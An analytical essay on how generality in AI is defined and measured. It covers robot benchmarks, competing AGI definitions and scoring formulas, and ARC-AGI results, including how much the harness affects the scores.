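The best overall policy as of 3 July 2026, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged 8.8 per cent across the five groups, compared with 76 per cent for the experts. (GPT-6 Astra's brief lead came later.)

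The policies did worst on the last group, which is the closest to what people usually mean by versatility. One task in this group is to pick up an object. The policies could grasp and had practised it many times for other goals, but they almost never did so when given this new instruction.

Policies also depended heavily on familiar surroundings. On the generalization tasks, which gave credit for partial progress, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 22 out of 100 in the standard scenes but only 1.6 when the researchers changed the objects, background, lighting and clutter. Spatial Forcing, a policy designed to better represent a scene's three-dimensional layout, fell from 21 to 7. A person who can stack bowls on a wooden table can also stack them on a plastic one.

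Ten of the policies also attempted the real tasks. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its 180 attempts, and one policy never succeeded. Performance varied greatly between tasks. π0.5 stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten and stood bottles up in five, but none of the ten policies plugged in a charger or earned partial credit on that task.

The success rate for π0.5 was 21.7 per cent on one pair of arms and 3.3 per cent on another. The benchmark covers several bodies, but each pair of arms had its own six tasks, so the results can't show whether the second pair was harder to control or had harder tasks.

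Human teleoperators succeeded at every real task on all three pairs of arms. They were very experienced and had helped to record the training data, and they may have had a better view than the policies got from their three cameras. But they used the same arms and grippers, so none of these tasks required better ones. This supports Binder's view that a clever controller can do a lot with a crude gripper, at least for the kinds of work in the benchmark.

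### Breadth and reliability

The company Generalist reports that its robot model GEN-1 is 99 per cent reliable on tasks it has been trained on. But results from the RoboDojo benchmark suggest that familiarity with a task doesn't fully explain how reliably a robot performs it. Chen and colleagues supplied 100 training demonstrations for each of the 34 simulated tasks outside the "open" group, which make up most of the benchmark, and the best success rates on these tasks were still below 15 per cent.

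One likely reason for the gap is limited practice, since a hundred demonstrations come to only about 35 minutes of recordings per task. RoboDojo's tasks were also difficult, and in the generalization group the scene changed between practice and test. Training on one task at a time isn't enough by itself to make a robot reliable. Two of the 30 entries were single-task policies, and both succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, though they were older or smaller designs than the leaders.

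A model's score can vary greatly with the difficulty of the tasks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies on 120 simulated household tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere. The policies had learned only from real robots, so the simulated scenes were new to them. π0.5 was again the best and succeeded 28 per cent of the time, four times its rate in RoboDojo's simulation. Both figures describe how the model does on one set of tasks after a certain amount of preparation, rather than its true level of ability.

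Establishing reliability also takes many test runs. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot with a 90 per cent success rate over 70 runs could have a true rate anywhere from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. By the same method, a robot that succeeds in 99 of 100 runs could have a true rate of about 94.6 per cent, and so fail about five times as often as the test suggests. This much testing is feasible for one task, but testing thousands of tasks, each on several robots and in different rooms, would take an enormous number of runs. It is therefore much harder to check that a robot is both versatile and reliable than to check that it is one or the other.

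The difference between an 80 and a 99 per cent success rate matters more when a job has many parts. A robot with a 99 per cent chance of success on each task will complete ten in a row about 90 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, the rate at which π0.7 folded shirts on the unfamiliar arms, it would do so about 11 per cent of the time. A person who drops a shirt usually notices and picks it up. Chen and colleagues identify recovering from errors as one of the main weaknesses of current policies, and a robot that could do it would need much less practice at each new job before anyone could rely on it.

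## Ways of defining and scoring generality

GPT-6 Astra can fill out a tax return, copy a picture with a robot arm and steer a car very slowly between cones. π0.7 can fold shirts and make espresso but can't do taxes. To decide whether either is general, we have to settle what range of tasks counts, how well the system must do them, whether excellence at some can make up for failure at others, and whether it must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them.

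The earliest definitions of AGI differed in how much weight they gave to learning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems new to the system.

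Definitions of AGI still differ. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes AGI as AI that can learn and reason like humans, while OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The charter's definition covers both the range of tasks (economically valuable work) and the level of performance (better than people). Because it requires only "most" of this work, a system could fail at nearly half of it and still qualify.

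### A map of the definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues map definitions of this kind along two axes. One separates doing from learning, and the other shows their four scopes. This table places the main definitions according to their wording.

| Scope | What a system can do | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anything computable | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's argument about brains and Turing machines |
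| Anything important | – | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis's definition of AGI; the ability list and the levels described below | François Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system picks up skills |
| Important things humans can do | OpenAI's charter | – |

Hassabis's definition of AGI covers the cognitive abilities people have, but his reply to LeCun was about everything a brain could learn in principle, so an objection to one doesn't necessarily count against the other.

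The map has no axis for level or evenness, so two definitions in the same square can still differ on whether a particular system qualifies. The distinction between doing and learning is also unclear, since learning is one of the things a system can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject almost every existing definition of general intelligence. They want a definition to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they call the ones based on human abilities inconsistent because they don't think human ability is general. They expect some readers to call this a quibble about words, and reply that researchers who take people as their model may aim too low.

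Byrnes's answer to Richards, that "general" means "not specific" rather than "universal", applies here too. Our vet works in general practice although she has never treated a whale. The worry about aiming too low is a reason to choose a different goal, but a definition based on human abilities is still consistent as long as it states that range.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition based on human abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult", and scores AI systems against this standard from 0 to 100 per cent.

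Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers adapted ten of the broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score.

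| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
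| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find every "x" in a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to learn the background again in every conversation. Developers compensate by giving the model a long record of earlier work to read each time. The researchers call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness, and say it takes a lot of computation and fails on jobs that last days or weeks.

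People rely on similar workarounds. The vet reads her notes on a dog before operating, and nobody counts that against her. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools. Under that rule, a model with good note-taking software could get credit for remembering last weekend's film. Notes help less with skills, though, because the vet gets better at delivering calves mainly by learning things she never writes down.

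The total also depends on the weights. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse. Working out an unstated rule from feedback, for which GPT-5 got no credit, is also worth one point, although people do something like this whenever they try unfamiliar controls.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and a later analysis shows how much such choices can matter. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) condensed the scores into two components, reasoning and knowledge, and left out sight and hearing. By this calculation, GPT-5 reached 54 per cent of a human baseline, or 72 per cent when the two kinds of long-term memory were also left out.

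A more serious problem is that Hendrycks and colleagues report no human scores. They explain that 100 per cent means mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. The vet might lose marks on calculus or art history. If typical graduates scored 80, GPT-5 would be closer to them than its score of 57 suggests.

The scores are also old, as the project's website gives figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out well before GPT-6 Astra. In late 2025, Adam Khoja, one of the researchers, gave a 50 per cent chance that some model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*. The team thought that ordinary research and engineering could fill every gap except long-term memory storage, which would need a breakthrough.

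### Whether a list made for people suits machines

Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. If everyone could recognise their own kitchen equally well, no factor for recognising kitchens would appear. CHC theory, which is based on factor analysis, could therefore miss something that every healthy adult can do and a machine can't.

A machine can have one ability but lack another that goes with it in people. GPT-4 got full marks for writing clear, well-organised text but none for tasks with single letters, such as guessing the missing one in "do_r". Any adult who can write a good essay can fill in that letter. Because these skills develop together in people, a psychologist can learn a lot about a person's reading and writing from a few short tests, but the same tests are a much less reliable guide to a machine's abilities.

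Researchers could look for groups of abilities in machines instead. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population of AI systems is hard to define. A company can make a million copies of one model or release ten slightly different versions, and either would change the correlations. Hendrycks and colleagues mention studies that found that many AI abilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in training. This pattern doesn't show that one mechanism is responsible.

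The list also leaves out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or motors. CHC theory itself is broader, and Jolakoski and colleagues count 16 broad abilities in it, including sensory and motor ones. A model with a perfect score might still be unable to learn to drive a loader, however good its cameras and controls.

Burnell and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, propose an alternative list that includes control of a body or robot. Their ten faculties are perception, generation (speech, writing and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and speed, which together make up a fifth of the marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, are not faculties of their own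 in this list. Burnell and colleagues want to measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

Both teams started from research on human thinking but arrived at different lists, so neither list can simply be a discovery about what intelligence is made of. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point. They think some human abilities probably won't matter in machines, and they note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

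Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up fixed lists. In their example, a robot designed to play only handball and badminton may fail at polo. They propose to define generality as a system's average performance over a range of tasks, and to draw a fresh, varied sample for each evaluation, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test. But someone still has to decide what range to sample from and how often each kind of task should appear, and Majumdar's theorem shows that this choice can change the verdict.

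### How even the scores have to be

Whatever list we use, we have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose one system scores 60 in all ten domains, while another scores 100 in five of them and 20 in the rest. Both have an ordinary average (arithmetic mean) of 60, although the second is very weak in half the domains.

Other kinds of average take more account of the low scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. For the uneven system this is the same as the square root of 100 × 20, which is about 45. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

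10 / (5 × 1/100 + 5 × 1/20) = 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33

For the even system, all three means are 60.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these into one measure. All three belong to a family with the formula

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the s's are the scores, n is the number of scores, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula doesn't work at 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati calculates M(p) for values from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives the area under the curve divided by its width.

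| | All ten at 60 | Five at 100, five at 20 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 45 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 60 | 38 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 33 | 0 |
| Fourati's overall score | 60 | 45 | 24 |

GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58 here because Fourati used slightly different domain scores from those in the table of abilities. GPT-4's overall score is 7.

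GPT-5's low score comes mostly from its zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 in that domain and matches GPT-5 in the others. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61, but the geometric mean would increase from 16 to about 55.

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31 with one thousandth instead, and about 4 with one trillionth. No memory test could distinguish these three levels, so the overall score depends partly on a number unrelated to GPT-5's abilities.

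Fourati argues that the stricter score is more realistic because it is closer to the models' results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on one of these, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on another. But percentages on different tests aren't equivalent, and easier tests would have given higher numbers and made the arithmetic mean look more realistic.

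The better argument is that a weakness in one ability can limit all the others. Surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of new events. He scored above average on an IQ test afterwards but needed care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that a system could reach 90 per cent on their own score with no long-term memory storage and still be severely impaired. They recommend publishing all ten results and not just the total.

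But a zero doesn't always have such serious effects. A vet who was born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, even though she could do most of the week's work and nobody would doubt that her intelligence was general. Fourati's formula treats her deafness and Molaison's amnesia the same way. To score evenness sensibly, we would have to know which abilities depend on which others, and these dependencies may be different in a machine.

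### Success and difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure generality separately from capability, without dividing tasks into domains. They count a system as fully general if it solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its spread, S, measures how far the curve is from a single sharp drop, and its generality is 1/S:

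S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

If the system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, the integral in the second formula equals Ψ²/2. The two terms then cancel, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three systems each solve half of all problems.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
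| Half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the system in the middle row, the integral of h × ½ from 0 to 10 is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. If all the subjects were equally difficult, a specialist that solved every problem in half of them and none in the others would get the same result. The measure can therefore detect specialisation even if the tester doesn't know what the system specialises in.

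Unlike g, the new measure also works for one individual at a time. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, factor analysis found no dominant general factor, but some individuals were very general by this measure. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so people who solved harder mazes weren't noticeably more or less consistent. About 13 per cent of participants did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

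Which system counts as the most general depends on how we measure difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge. They compared 419 programs that sort irises into three species and measured the difficulty of each flower in two ways. A different program scored as the most general under each measure.

Moravec's paradox makes choosing a difficulty scale a bigger problem when we compare people with machines. A chess program that can't control a robot's legs looks very specialised if we judge difficulty by how many people fail. But if we judge it by how much computing a task needs, people look specialised because they can walk but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. We can't use the formula to decide which scale is right, so it doesn't settle the argument between LeCun and Hassabis.

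### Levels and profiles

Other schemes grade systems by level. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and generality separately. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. At each level a system may be narrow or general. The paper classes AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI.

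This makes it possible to call an early chatbot general without calling it good. But the scheme has only two grades of generality, and although a general system must reach the required level on most cognitive tasks, there is no fixed list of those tasks. The comparison with skilled adults also makes the standard higher than it sounds. A system's Portuguese translation is compared only with the work of people who can translate Portuguese, so a competent system must match the median translator, the median accountant and so on, which no single person, including the vet, could do.

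Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed a finer scale of generality in 2025, with five degrees ranging from an agent that does one specialised task to a fully general one. They grade autonomy, effectiveness and the complexity of an agent's goals separately. A system that can do a huge range of work but needs a person to approve every step would therefore rank high for generality and low for autonomy. OpenAI's charter combines the two, so under its definition the same system would not be AGI.

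Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, now prefer a profile to a single level. They would give the same tests to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of people the system beats in each of the ten faculties. The tests should be private, so that developers can't train on the answers, and independent experts should check them. Burnell and colleagues haven't yet scored any real systems this way and say good tests are still lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social skills.

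Such a profile would provide the comparison with people that Hendrycks and colleagues' scores lack. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. But well under half of those people would be above the median in all ten themselves. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be about one in a thousand; because they are related, the real share would be higher. A system with that profile would therefore be more evenly able than most of the people it was compared with.

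### Scoring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system with SAI can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, so the system doesn't have to be good at everything already. One that knows nothing about ultrasound scanners could still do well if it learned about them quickly.

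This captures the ability to learn new skills, which a list of abilities can easily miss. A test of the vet's skills on Wednesday morning would have given her no credit for learning to use the new scanner by bedtime.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to test learning partly because nobody can test every skill. But nobody can test how fast a system learns every task either. Testers could measure either learning or existing skills on a sample of tasks, but they would have to choose the sample in both cases.

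Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility" so that a system gets no credit for learning useless ones. They admit that they haven't defined utility, and say the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument. However, that choice can change which system scores better. Suppose system A learns to use a new scanner in 2 hours and a new loader in 50, while system B takes 10 hours for each. If the two tasks are equally useful, B does better, averaging 10 hours to A's 26. If the scanner accounts for 90 per cent of the usefulness, A does better, because its weighted average falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 hours while B's stays at 10. The weights would differ depending on whether they were based on paid work, public opinion or the needs of sick animals.

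The definition also leaves open what counts as speed. A network might practise on a thousand simulated loaders at once and become competent in two hours. It would have learned in less time than a person who needed 20 hours, but it would have used 2,000 hours of practice. Elapsed time is the right measure for an owner with a good simulator, but the amount of practice matters more for a new machine that nobody has simulated.

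The definition also does not require a system to keep its old skills. A system that forgot how to use the scanner whenever it learned to drive the loader could still adapt quickly to each, but it would be a poor replacement for the vet, who may need both on the same day. Goldfeder and colleagues might accept this, since they prefer separate specialists. If so, a high SAI score would not show that one system was as versatile as a person.

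Prior knowledge also complicates the comparison. A model that has read a thousand scanner manuals may seem to learn the next scanner almost instantly, although it is mostly using what it already knew. The vet and LeCun's 17-year-old learner driver benefit from experience in the same way. To compare how well people and machines learn, rather than how much they already knew, testers need tasks that are as unfamiliar as possible to both.

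## Tests that use unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a test of this kind in 2019 and has since helped to build two more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in the right rules or supplying enough training data. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

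Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned the game using an ability that could have been applied to many other things. We can't draw the same conclusion about a chess program, because its programmers may have given it methods that work only for chess. Goldfeder and colleagues treat the fact that Magnus Carlsen plays worse than the best programs as evidence that people are specialists, but on Chollet's view the relevant fact is that Carlsen had to learn the game.

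### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

All these quantities except skill are shares of the information in the shortest program that does the task well. Prior knowledge is the share the system has at the start, and experience is the share it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share that neither supplies and the system has to work out. Chollet then weights each task by how much we value it and takes the average.

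If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The formula also covers systems with different starting knowledge. Suppose systems A and B learn to use a new ultrasound scanner equally well, with a skill of 1. A starts with a tenth of the information, gets three tenths from practice and works out the other six tenths, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. B has already studied many similar scanners, so it starts with six tenths, gets two tenths from practice and works out the other two tenths. It scores 0.2 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25.

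B needed less practice, so a measure based on learning speed, such as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, could rank it first. Chollet's formula ranks A first because A achieved more relative to what it started with, though a clinic that needed someone to run the scanner tomorrow would sensibly choose B. The formula would also give a score close to zero to a system that could already do every task, since it would have nothing left to work out. Chollet accepts this because he considers skill and intelligence different things. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that learning efficiency is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

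Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Chollet's practical solution is to give everyone unfamiliar tasks meant to require no knowledge beyond some basic assumptions about objects, simple geometry, small numbers and creatures that pursue goals. Many developmental psychologists think people are born with these assumptions.

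### The first two versions

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might move the coloured shapes to the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule, which is different in every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid.

The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. Language models that answered without reasoning first did badly, whatever their size. The first to do well were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason step by step. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder rules, which take people about five minutes to work out instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen,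 scored 91.25 per cent, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 98.5 per cent on the first version of the test and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from general ability. When Google's Gemini 3 took the ARC-AGI-2 test, it received the colours only as numbers, but its reasoning referred to them by the correct names. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Small specialist systems can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76 per cent of a public set. The model has no other use, so a high score on a test meant to measure general intelligence doesn't prove that a system is general.

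### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of 135 short video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The message to AI models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The games contain no words, numbers, or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key.

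In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then use it to paint a copy of the pattern in the corner of the screen. A new player first has to try the keys to find out which one turns the bucket and which applies the paint. She then has to realise that the pattern is the goal and plan the moves to reproduce it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what she has learned in harder ways. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names the four abilities involved as exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

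These games are closer than most tests to what the vet did in the cab of the borrowed loader. But the loader's load would keep swinging while the vet thought, whereas nothing happens in the games between the player's moves, so a model can think for any length of time.

A player's score depends on how many actions she takes to finish each level. Every command that affects the game counts as an action, while thinking is free. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts. Players therefore can't practise for nothing, as the models could in Anthropic's pinball game. The formula for each level is

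score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight, so a player who finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most 67 per cent. A player who beats the human figure on a level gets a small bonus for that level, but no game's score can exceed 100 per cent.

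ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco to set the human figures. They had no training and got one attempt at each game. The foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least one person finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In its published results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. The 110 hidden games, which the foundation uses for official scores and contests, are harder.

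At launch, the foundation claimed that people solve all the games while AI scores below 1 per cent. The forum user momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its method to get the result it wanted. The complaint is fair about the human side of the comparison. The scoring also made slow models look worse than they were because, according to the technical report, a run ends once the model has used five times the human number of actions. A model that would have finished a level with six times the human number scores nothing. But recordings of the early models playing show that they usually hadn't understood the games.

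### From under 1 per cent to 100

Between spring and November 2026, scores rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. ARC Prize now runs models with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move, using features from the model's developer.

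| Model | When (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

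ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest scores without naming the harness, which makes the newest models look further ahead of the July ones than they are. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon with both the standard harness and the adapter. He reports 81.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 with the standard harness, so the 97.7 per cent in *Results* must come from the adapter. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, has 99.1 per cent, presumably also with the adapter. With the standard harness alone, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to 81 per cent in well under a year.

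ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of the early recordings. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and had detected the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts. Both models also kept mistaking the games for ones from their training, such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as the bat-and-ball game Breakout. In another game, Opus won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level, where it no longer worked.

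A score of 7.8 per cent in July was about 18 times GPT-5.5's. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto said that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent later in July.

Some researchers doubted that Opus 5 had become so much better at learning in general. Anthropic had developed it after the format of the games became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

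In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Greg Kamradt, one of the makers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result may be a fluke and that Opus 5 did better on Witness overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this if Opus 5 had become somewhat better at learning unfamiliar games and had also had practice with games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

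The winning entry in the public ARC-AGI-3 contest, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on the private games, more than GPT-6 Astra's standard score on a different hidden set. The contest entries were built specifically for the benchmark, so their scores partly measure the skill of their designers.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. This is a demanding comparison because the human median includes only people who completed that level. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

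Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand, a little like algebra. In a game with extending arms, for example, a short line recorded which arm to lengthen, which to pull back and in what order. Opus 5 had also turned games into algebra, but Astra's notes were more precise and held more information.

In a separate test, ARC Prize connected Astra to PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze patrolled by guards, Astra wrote a program to find a route, then added others to handle fights and predict where the guards would go. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on screen. This is a small example of Byrnes's idea that a general system can build the specialist tools it lacks. But the human players had no computer, or even a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

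Counting only actions also leaves out the work of choosing them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The people cost the foundation about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses for finishing. Needing few actions would be a great advantage with a real loader, where a wrong move can break something. It matters less on a screen, where mistakes do no damage and a person would be much cheaper at these prices.

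### Whether the harness is part of the system

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The adapter contains no advice about the games. It preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when the record gets long. With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after every move, except for what it has written in its notes.

Astra's scores suggest that this forgetting was its main difficulty. Across the reasoning settings, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. The adapter also made it about 3.7 times as fast overall and nearly halved the text it had to process on games it solved with both harnesses.

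ARC Prize originally refused to count results from any special harness, arguing that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It had good evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University who had seen three of the games built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one public game from zero to 97.1 per cent, but the score on another game stayed at zero. The harness supplied a strategy, devised by people, that happened to suit some games.

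Preserving a model's reasoning is different, because it helps in the same way on any task. Human players keep their train of thought during a game, and nobody counts that as outside help. The adapter's score is therefore the fairer one to compare with people's, and it fits Burnell and colleagues' proposal to test the whole system with its built-in tools. The standard score is still useful, since every model gets the same software and deciding what to write down is itself a skill. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard score but trails slightly with the adapter.

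A simple rule would be to count software as part of the system if it stays the same for every task and nobody adjusts it for the test. Memory could meet this rule, but a strategy for bucket games would not. But neither harness tests whether a model would still know how to play a week later, because the games only test memory over one session. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the games and still get a zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did from Hendrycks and colleagues.

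### The moving goal

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and are much simpler than the real world. It says it made clear at launch that mastering the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

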